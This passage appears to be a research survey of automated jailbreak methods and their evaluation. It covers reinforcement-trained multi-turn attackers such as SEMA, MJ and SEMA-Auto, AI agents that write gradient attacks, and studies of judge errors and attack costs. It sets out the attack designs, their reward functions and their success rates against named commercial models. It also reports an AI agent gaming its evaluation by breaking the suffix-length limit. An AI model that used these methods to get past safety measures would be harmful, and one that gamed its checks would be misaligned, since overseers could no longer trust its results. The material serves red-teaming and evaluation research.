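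StrongREJECT was used both to train the attacker and to score it, so the results are worth checking with another judge. With HarmBench's classifier, training raised success on the circuit-breaker model only from 50% to 60%, compared with 25% to 72% under StrongREJECT. On plain Llama 3, success was 88% both before and after training. Two models with adversarial training still showed gains of 20 points or more. A high rate before training leaves less room for improvement, and with 512 tries even an occasional false positive can produce a high rate. Still, part of the gain seems specific to the judge used in training, although IHO also stayed ahead when people checked the replies.

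Limbach and colleagues then attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed filter, with 128 tries at each of 40 requests. They chose GLM after OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had research access for red teaming. The untrained attacker succeeded on 27.5% of requests, compared with 85% for an attacker trained against GLM itself and 92.5% for one trained against Qwen2.5 32B. The last two results differ by only three requests. Limbach and colleagues suggest that the attacker trained against Qwen, the weaker model, had more successes to learn from early in training. In their wider transfer tests, however, attackers did best on targets about as robust as the one they had trained against.

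The same training cycle can update other attackers. After three cycles, PAIR with Llama 3 as its attacker model did better on every target tested except the one with circuit breakers. On that target, the average score for training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but fewer replies scored above 0.8. Limbach and colleagues suspect that the attacker had learned to ask milder questions, which drew slightly harmful replies more often.

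### Keeping a conversation on the original request

A conversation gives an attacker more opportunities to drift towards milder questions. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this intent drift. In their example, a conversation began with a request for help breaking into a computer and ended with a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The target did not refuse the request, but it did not answer it either.

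SEMA's attacker writes all its messages before the conversation starts, so it never sees a reply. Feng and colleagues chose this design partly because an attacker that reads replies can drift towards harmless subjects after a mildly evasive one early on. The design also makes the search smaller, since the attacker explores only sequences of prompts, not every combination of prompts and replies.

The first of two training stages deals with attackers that refuse to write the messages or put them in the wrong format. The program begins each answer so that the attacker continues a numbered list, then trains the attacker on the lists it produces. Without this stage, a small Llama 3.2 attacker kept refusing and learned nothing.

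The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. SEMA uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same request. If three sequences earn rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.4, so the update makes the third more likely and the other two less likely.

GPT-4.1-mini scores the target's last reply for how well it matches the original request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is

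R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Multiplying by the alignment score discourages drift. Suppose a long essay on the ethics of hacking scores 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail. Its reward is ½ × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.05. Without the alignment factor, it would be 0.5.

Feng and colleagues removed that factor in one experiment, and average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the target refused less often. When they rewarded only the absence of refusal phrases, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, but a stricter judge found no successes.

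With one sequence per request, SEMA had the following success rates. The judge was GPT-4o-mini for AdvBench and HarmBench's classifier for HarmBench.

| Target | AdvBench: SEMA | AdvBench: Crescendo | HarmBench: SEMA | HarmBench: Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.9% | 36.0% | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 35.2% | 70.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3% | 48.5% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

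The attacker trained on 80% of AdvBench, so the HarmBench columns are the fairer test. The comparison with Crescendo is fairest on GPT-4.1-mini, because Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo's conversations against that model and reused the resulting prompts on the two open models. They ran X-Teaming against GPT-4o in the same way, and it reached 24.2% on Llama 3.1. In a later paper from the same group, it reached 46.5%.

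The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B was much harder to attack. On HarmBench, a version of SEMA succeeded on 57.9% of requests as judged by the refusal-phrase check, 39.0% by HarmBench's classifier and 15.1% by GPT-4o-mini. Crescendo also reached 15.1% as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

A 3-billion-parameter attacker succeeded most often when training allowed seven turns, and less often when it allowed ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that such a small model cannot reliably write ten good messages in a row.

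### Credit for individual turns

SEMA's reward depends only on the last reply, and every message in the sequence shares it. An attacker that writes one message at a time needs a more specific signal, because some messages make progress at once and others only prepare for later ones. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, address this credit-assignment problem by scoring the reply to every message and giving each turn its own learning signal:

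Aₜ = w₁ Iₜ + w₂ Fₜ

Iₜ compares the score at turn t with the scores at the same turn in other conversations about the same request. Fₜ does the same for the total score of all later turns. One version of MJ uses fixed weights w₁ and w₂, and the other calculates them from the spread of the scores.

One three-turn conversation might score 0.8, 0 and 0, and another 0, 0 and 0.6. If every turn received its conversation's total, the update would reward the first conversation's useless third message and penalise the second's successful one, because 0.8 is higher than 0.6. MJ compares the third turns directly, 0 against 0.6, and credits the second conversation's message. That conversation's first message can also earn credit through F, because a success came later.

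Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on four open models with three sets of requests, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. MJ's success rate averaged 98.3% with calculated weights and 97.9% with fixed ones, compared with 86.6% for SEMA. A request counted as a success if any reply in any of three five-turn conversations did, so each request had up to 15 chances.

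That rule favours MJ, which trains on the score of every reply, over SEMA, which aims only for the last one. When Park and colleagues ran one conversation and judged only its final reply, the two methods almost tied on Llama 3.1, the target used in training, with 71.4% for MJ and 71.1% for SEMA. On four other models, MJ averaged 57.2% against SEMA's 43.9%. Training on every reply's score may therefore help more on new targets than on the training target, although MJ's ability to read replies, which SEMA lacks, could also explain the difference.

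MJ's successful attacks took 1.7 turns on average to first succeed, and SEMA's took 3.1. Many of MJ's successes therefore needed little or no build-up, so its results are only partial evidence about long conversations.

The attacker that was trained against Llama succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, one of those four models. Attackers trained against GPT-OSS-20B itself succeeded 88% to 96% of the time under the more generous rule, and did at least as well on the other open models. The change of rule accounts for some of this increase, but training on the harder target clearly helped.

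### Reading replies and deciding when to stop

MJ receives the target's replies but runs for a fixed number of turns, and SEMA keeps sending its prepared messages even after the target has complied. An extra message wastes a query and can prompt the target to start refusing again. Attacks such as Crescendo avoid this by having a judge check every reply, which takes extra computation and can end the attack too early if the judge wrongly marks a reply as a success.

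In *SEMA-AUTO*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that reads the conversation at each turn and decides for itself whether to stop or write another message. It needs no judge during the attack.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the attacker when to stop. Within one or two updates, the attacker either always stopped after the first message or never stopped, which Feng and colleagues call decision collapse. Adding a penalty for extra turns or a bonus for stopping correctly did not reliably prevent it. Rewards apply only to decisions that occur in the sampled conversations, so once the attacker no longer tries one of the two options, no reward can make that option more likely.

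The solution has two parts. First, the program runs prepared sequences against the practice target, scores the replies and labels each turn with the correct decision. The attacker learns from these examples before reinforcement learning begins. Second, the reinforcement learning includes a separate loss for the decision:

L = L_attack + α × L_decision

L_attack uses SEMA's reward for the last reply. L_decision is the negative log probability the attacker assigns to the correct decision. The program can calculate this loss for both options even if the attacker never samples one of them.

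The test had equal numbers of cases for stopping and continuing, so an attacker that always made the same choice would score 50%. Accuracy was about 60% without the decision loss and 92% with the highest loss weight tested. Any weight above zero also raised the attack's success rate.

SEMA-Auto used an average of 2.7 turns on AdvBench, compared with SEMA's fixed seven. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both had trained against, SEMA-Auto reached 77.5%, slightly below SEMA's 79.0%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model that neither had trained against, SEMA-Auto reached 76.0% and SEMA 54.8%. This pattern fits the idea that reading the target's replies helps most when the target behaves differently from the one used in training.

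The three conversational attackers have different training costs.

| | SEMA | MJ | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attacker model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Scoring model in training | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4.1 |
| Replies scored in each practice conversation | the last | all | all |

SEMA needs one paid scoring call per practice conversation. MJ scores every reply but uses an open model that can run on the attacker's own hardware. SEMA-Auto pays for a larger commercial model to score every reply in training, but needs no judge after training.

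Attackers trained only on Llama did poorly against the most resistant models, so Feng and colleagues trained new versions directly against each of four of these models. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with one conversation per request and HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, no training | 47.2% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
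| X-Teaming, no training | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| SEMA, trained on each target | 61.6% | 40.9% | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| SEMA-Auto, trained on each target | 80.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 38.4% |

With ten conversations per request, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 91.8% of requests against GPT-5.4 and 95.6% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These are some of the highest rates for an automated attack on recent commercial models, but the attackers had been trained against those same models, unlike Crescendo and X-Teaming. Such training did not always work. TRACE, another trained attacker that reads replies, reached only 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra.

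### Agents that write gradient attacks

An outer cycle can also improve the search algorithm instead of an attacker model. *Claudini* (March 2026, updated in June) describes AI agents that write new gradient attacks but never write jailbreak prompts themselves. An agent starts with the code and results of 33 published methods, most of them descendants of GCG. It then repeatedly reads the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computation and inspects the outcome.

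The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if a suffix made the model label a harmful message as safe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method, an improved GCG called I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of them. Two independent runs by the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

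A second experiment tested whether agents could find better algorithms in general. The attacks had to make a model output ten random tokens. Such a sequence has no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 published methods with Optuna, a standard tuning program, using 100 trials for each. The table shows the loss on Qwen2.5 7B, where lower is better.

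| Source of the algorithm | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best published method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Kimi and Opus did about equally well on new targets, and their best algorithms relied on the same idea. GLM did worse than the tuning program. The GPT-5.5 row leaves out a version with an even lower loss, which started the search with the target text already inside the suffix. The agent found this shortcut within eight attempts, after noticing that the suffix was longer than the target text, and the researchers told it to stop using it.

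The algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text take over a model's behaviour. They had to make the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction, a task they had not been trained on. The best algorithms from Opus and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, GPT-5.5's in 92% and the best tuned published method in 82%.

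The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When they started with only GCG instead of the full library, the best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Opus's 2.12 was worse than the 1.70 Optuna reached by tuning a published method. Both agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find one of the missing methods, so the test probably understates how much they relied on published work.

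*Claudini* attributes most of the progress to combining known methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. Late in one run, Opus began to game the evaluation by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. These changes lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests.

These results show that gradient search still had room to improve in 2026, since tuning alone cut the loss of the best published method by more than half. They also show that comparisons with the original GCG can understate what gradient search can do. The IHO experiments, for example, tested GCG, a 2023 algorithm, against a 2024 defence, and a newer gradient attack might do better.

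The position has changed less for commercial models. *Claudini* shows that an algorithm developed on some models works on others, but only when it is run again with access to the new model's weights. It does not show that the suffixes transfer. Trained attackers and model-guided loops have therefore replaced gradient search where the weights are secret or a filter surrounds the model. Whether they have also replaced it on open models is unsettled, because neither the IHO paper nor *Claudini* compares its attack with the other's.

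## Studies of how success and cost are measured

Claims about which attack works best are based on a success rate and a cost, which researchers calculate in different ways. The success rate depends on the judge they use, and the cost depends on which expenses they count.

### Six judges and 100 replies

When Chao and colleagues revised the PAIR paper, they tested six possible judges on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, using requests from AdvBench. Three experts labelled every pair and agreed 95% of the time. Their majority vote served as the correct label.

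| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Failures counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| GCG's refusal-phrase rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Classifier based on BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because anyone can download it and because they considered false alarms worse than missed jailbreaks. They describe its false-alarm rate as the lowest, but GPT-4 Turbo tied with it and the BERT classifier had a lower one. The sample was also small. The percentages fit 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures, so Llama Guard's 7% is four of those failures, and its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 17%.

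These errors change the success rate that a paper reports:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If 60% of the replies are harmful, Llama Guard would count 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.07, or about 35%, as jailbreaks, and the phrase rule would count 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.23, or about 60%. The phrase rule gets the total right only because its false positives and misses cancel out, and about 15% of the replies it counts are not jailbreaks. At lower true rates, the false positives would outnumber the misses and the rule would overstate the total.

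| True rate | Llama Guard reports | Phrase rule reports | GPT-4 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 60% | 62% |
| 30% | 21% | 41% | 39% |
| 10% | 12% | 29% | 24% |

If 10% of attacks truly succeeded, about seven in ten of the successes counted by the phrase rule would be false. False alarms therefore matter most for targets that resist most attacks.

Xu and colleagues tested judges partly by how far their success rates differed from the human rate. The gap was 8.33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 0.34 points for a judge made of several cooperating agents. This measure compares only totals, so the phrase rule would score almost perfectly in the 60% example. They also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both kinds of error. Llama Guard scored 0.90 and the multi-agent judge scored 0.99, but the multi-agent judge used 18 times as many tokens and took 47 times as long. The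 counts from the PAIR test give Llama Guard an F1 of only about 0.66. The two teams used different replies, and perhaps different versions of Llama Guard, so a judge's accuracy in one study is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

### Empty jailbreaks

In jailbreak tests, a reply that doesn't refuse but is still useless is called an empty jailbreak. For example, a model asked for a bread recipe might answer "Of course! Combine your ingredients and bake until done", which doesn't tell the reader how to bake bread.

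*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human judgement, and that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. For example, a model that can multiply 17 by 24 may get it wrong when the question and answer are in an unfamiliar cipher.

The StrongREJECT judge rates how useful a reply is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints its instructions. The judge records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt, so borderline replies tend to score well.

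Since StrongREJECT produces a number between 0 and 1, researchers must choose a cut-off for success. The cut-off had a large effect in tests of IHO, the attacker that Limbach and colleagues trained on StrongREJECT's scores. The table gives success rates on the 40 requests kept out of training, with 512 tries each. Best-of-N makes random changes to the text of a request and resamples.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 32B, score above 0.5 | Qwen2.5 32B, above 0.8 | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, above 0.5 | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, above 0.8 |
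|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97% | 80% | 3% | 0% |
| PAIR, first prompts only | 100% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 57% | 55% | 12% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100% | 78% | 68% | 17% |
| IHO | 100% | 90% | 100% | 72% |

At the lower cut-off, all five attacks look equally good on Qwen. At the higher one, they are up to 33 points apart.

Any single cut-off also produces odd results for scores close to it. In an example from Limbach and colleagues, four replies that each score 0.49 count as a failure at a cut-off of 0.5, while one reply at 0.51 and three at 0 count as a success. They propose averaging over all cut-offs and all numbers of tries, which gives the first set 0.49 and the second 0.32.

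### Human checks of flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. The labels cover only replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. Labellers judged whether the model was willing to comply, so a harmful answer with factual mistakes still counted as harmful.

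The paper counts 1,437 of the replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but the percentages beside these numbers are swapped. It notes that low harm ratings were more common than high ones, which suggests that the counts are right. If so, only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

Four other judges then assessed a selection of these replies, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than chance. This shows that these judges are bad at correcting StrongREJECT's mistakes. It doesn't measure their accuracy on all replies, because the selection left out the obvious refusals, which make up most of an attack's output and are easy to classify.

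Best-of-N's success rate fell the most after the human check, because the method can send up to 10,000 versions of a request and a single false alarm counts as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Limbach and colleagues ran a similar check on IHO and two other attacks. One of the researchers labelled up to 100 flagged replies for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which combination had produced them. The largest published gap was for the untrained attacker that IHO starts from, not IHO itself, against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. StrongREJECT counted 36.7% of requests as successes and the human labeller counted 11.7%, which fits 22 and 7 out of 60. The researchers report this as a 213% overestimate, meaning that StrongREJECT's figure was about three times the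 human one.

In other cases there were too many flagged replies to label, so Limbach and colleagues estimated a corrected rate. If a share p of the flagged replies is truly harmful and a request has K of them, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

When p is 30%, a request with one flagged reply has a 30% chance of being a real success, and a request with five has an 83% chance. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but if the judge misreads a request the same way every time, all five flags could be false. After the correction, IHO's success rates fell, especially on the model with circuit breakers, but IHO remained clearly ahead of the untrained attacker. Only one person did the labelling, so the study can't show whether others would have agreed.

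### One judge for steering and scoring

In the revised PAIR experiments, Llama Guard both guided the attack and judged whether it succeeded, so any response it wrongly flagged as unsafe ended the search and counted as a success.

Even rare judging mistakes add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60% in 90 replies and 99% in 512. An attack that never worked could then appear to have a high success rate. Real mistakes cluster on certain requests and kinds of reply, so a target that always refuses bluntly would trigger far fewer false alarms.

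Repeated tries also make it impossible to correct PAIR's results with error rates for single replies. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate, using PAIR's measured 88% on Vicuna, gives (0.88 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.07), or 176%, which is impossible. Over many replies, Llama Guard has more chances both to detect a real jailbreak and to raise a false alarm.

A second judge for the final score helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an attack never works, but the first judge's false alarms give it a 60% success rate. An independent second judge that wrongly flags 7% of replies would cut this to about 4%. If the second judge instead repeated three-quarters of the first judge's mistakes, the rate would still be 45%. Real judges may be closer to the second case. Schwinn and colleagues found that one judge was right only 17% of the time on replies that all the other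 judges had misjudged, and another was right 30% of the time. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

Training an attacker on a judge's scores makes the problem worse, because the attacker learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Limbach and colleagues considered this when they chose a judge for IHO. Aegis, a safety classifier, counted empty replies as successes, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to the gibberish that the circuit-breaker model produces when its defence works. An attacker trained with either judge could have earned a reward without getting a useful answer.

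Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether flagged replies became more harmful as an attack went on, and found no consistent increase in the human ratings. An attack could still have improved by producing harmful replies more often at the same severity, which this measure would not detect.

### Disagreement among judges and refusals by attackers

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gave the attacker model only the target's replies, not their scores. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. All three scored every reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (a complete answer), and a jailbreak required scores of 4 or more from at least two judges.

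The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined a request but may have acknowledged its context, and the judges scored the reply 1, 2 and 1. Such disagreements don't affect the success rate, since 1 and 2 both count as failures. Every judge gave at least a 4 to each of the four jailbreaks the study recorded. Each model also judged its own replies, but the sample was too small to show whether it favoured them.

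The study included only 15 conversations, one for each pairing of five requests with three targets. Four succeeded, a rate of 26.7% with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 55%, so the study provides little evidence about which model is safest.

The paper also finds that a target can look safer than it is when the attacker model refuses to write attacks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of these requests, so a program that moves on after each refusal would send only about 13 of 90 planned queries. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the attacks. The Llama model still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The paper describes this as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but those five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so the effect was probably small.

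In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, the trained attacker also drifted from its task. After about 15 turns it began to copy the target's friendly tone, and eventually it thanked the target for its insights instead of pursuing the request. A lower turn limit and an explicit instruction reduced the problem.

### Evaluations, messages and running time

Chao and colleagues list GCG's 256,000 evaluations (500 steps of 512 candidates) as queries, alongside an average of 10 queries for PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna. But each GCG evaluation is a local computation, a single pass over a short text whose ending is already given. A PAIR query is a message to the target model, which then generates a reply of up to 150 tokens.

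Running times allow a more direct comparison.

| | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Memory | 366 MB of ordinary memory | 72 GB on a graphics processor |
| Price | $0.026 | not given |

GCG took about 190 times as long as PAIR. Assuming an A100 GPU rents for $2 an hour, a GCG run would cost $3.60, about 140 times as much as a PAIR run. The PAIR figures are for Vicuna, the easiest target in the experiments, and PAIR would take longer and cost more on a harder model.

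### The cost of failed attempts

PAIR's published query averages leave out failed attacks, which use the whole budget of 90. On GPT-4, where 48% of attacks succeeded, the average was 23.7. With failures included, the number of queries spent for each success is

23.7 + 90 × 0.52 / 0.48 ≈ 121

The same calculation for the other targets changes their order.

| Target | Success rate | Queries in a successful attack | Queries per success, with failures |
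|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |

Claude Instant appears to have one of the lowest costs among the targets when only successful attempts are counted, but it has the highest when failed attempts are included. The last two figures are very uncertain because they are based on four and three successes, respectively.

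GCG's cost needs the same adjustment. It succeeded on 56% of requests for Vicuna, so each success took about 457,000 evaluations.

### Expenses that papers leave out

With the calls to the attacker model and the judge included, PAIR's 121 queries per success on GPT-4 become about 363 model calls.

Xu and colleagues counted tokens instead, including tokens used by any helper models. They ran 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B. Six of those attacks appear here with their success rates on that model.

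| Attack | Tokens per request | Seconds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% |
| PAP | 13,790 | 48 | 39.0% |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% |

CodeAttacker puts the request into a fixed template, and ReNeLLM hides it inside a harmless-looking task. ReNeLLM nearly matched ActorBreaker with about a fourteenth of the tokens. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) similarly reports that PAIR often succeeded but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM.

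The attacks that need little computation rely on templates and strategies that people designed beforehand, and the table doesn't include that work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that, in the extreme case, a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as needing no computation at all. Such prompts may also stop working when a developer updates the model, and then someone has to write new ones.

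Cost comparisons can also leave out training, as query budgets usually do. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) compares the time needed to generate each prompt but excludes one-time preparation and training. Many papers don't discuss cost at all. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assessed attacks by success rate alone.

Blocked accounts are harder to measure in money, but they limit what researchers can test. Limbach and colleagues decided not to attack Anthropic's models after OpenAI suspended their account. Schwinn and colleagues avoided commercial models because sending them harmful text, even just to have it judged, often led to a suspension. An attack that needs few messages therefore has an advantage against commercial models beyond its lower token cost.

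### Attacks compared in total computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put the attacker, target and judge on one scale by counting arithmetic operations. They estimate the cost of running a model as

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 trillion operations to read 100 tokens. Computing a gradient adds a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

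One study compared GCG, PAIR and an attack that picks at random from eight hand-written disguises. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of 200 HarmBench requests.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Hand-written disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
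| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | never reached 50% | 31.3 | 21.2 |

The hand-written disguises took the least computation on every model, and GCG took the most. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG took about ten times as much as PAIR.

Each attack had at most ten steps, and GCG tried only 128 candidates per step, for a maximum of 1,280, or half a percent of a standard run. The results therefore cover the early, low-compute part of each search and can't show what GCG achieves with its usual settings.

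The absolute numbers are also doubtful. At the text lengths given in the paper, one call to the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the table shows for some complete attacks. If the judge did use that many, every step of every attack would take that much more computation, and the gap between GCG and the others would narrow.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen2.5 models resist GCG better, partly because GCG needed twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase would have occurred even if GCG had needed the same number of steps on both models. The drop in GCG's ten-step success rate, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence of resistance.

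By the same formula, a standard GCG run takes roughly 670,000 trillion operations, assuming a 13-billion-parameter target, 100 tokens per candidate and 500 full steps. PAIR used 74,162 tokens per request in the tests by Xu and colleagues. If a model of the same size processed them all, that would take about 1,900 trillion operations, or 350 times less. This estimate combines figures from different experiments, but it is of the same order as the 190-fold difference in running time. GCG's 256,000 evaluations are 12,800 times PAIR's 20 queries, but that ratio greatly overstates PAIR's advantage in computation.

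*Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single total mixes resources with different practical limits. An attacker can rent more graphics processors but may not be able to send more messages without the provider noticing. Outsiders also generally don't know the exact computation inside a closed commercial model. *Fair ASR* therefore compares black-box attacks by giving each the same number of calls to the target.

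## Comparisons at an equal budget

Two attacks that send the same number of messages are still hard to compare unless the same judges score both and someone has measured how well repetition alone works.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at the first try. If every try at every request has an independent 10% chance, ten tries succeed on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of requests. If the attack instead always works on one request in ten and never on the others, ten tries still succeed on only 10%. Most real attacks fall between these cases, so researchers have to run the repeated tries instead of calculating the result from the first-try rate.

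*AutoAdv* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded on 86% of requests in five-turn conversations, compared with 35% in a single turn. If single-turn tries were independent, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time, but if repeated tries always gave the same result, the success rate would stay at 35%. We would need the single-turn attack's success rate after five tries to tell how much of the gain came from the conversation and how much from the extra messages.

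### Five multi-turn attacks under the same limits

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming in one program. It ran all five on 159 HarmBench requests and varied the budget and the judging separately.

With the larger budget, each attack kept its original settings but was limited to 50 exchanges with the target per request. X-Teaming could send 70 messages in its developers' tests, so even the larger budget restricted it. With the smaller budget, every attack was limited to ten exchanges, could retry a turn at most three times and could not restart.

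Under each attack's own judging, an attempt counted as a success if the attack's built-in judge rated it as one. The stricter test required three judges to agree. Two are yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the third uses a five-point scale based on ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. The table shows success rates on GPT-5.

| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
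|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack fell from 129 successes to 18 because it depended on both a large budget and a lenient judge. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needed the extra exchanges, but it lost most of its successes when the other judges also had to agree. On GPT-4o, that requirement cut its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. Chain of Attack's judge recorded less than half as many successes for Foot-in-the-Door as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did, although the two judges gave similar rates for most other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to it.

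ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on all four target models when the budget shrank. After a failure, it normally starts again from a different person or thing connected with the subject, and the smaller budget rules that out. X-Teaming could no longer try a new plan, and Chain of Attack had fewer chances to go back a turn. Crescendo's success rate changed by at most five points.

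With both controls in place, the ranking changed on every target.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |

When each method was scored by its own judge and had the larger budget, Crescendo came last on GPT-5 and fourth on the other three models. Here it came second on GPT-5 and first on the others, but its differences from X-Teaming are small. The largest is 7.5 points, or about 12 requests, and chance could explain a gap of that size on any one model. With three judges, Foot-in-the-Door did better on Llama 3 70B with ten exchanges (28.9%) than with 50 (23.3%), which gives an idea of how noisy the results are.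 The lead of Crescendo and X-Teaming over ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door is much more reliable.

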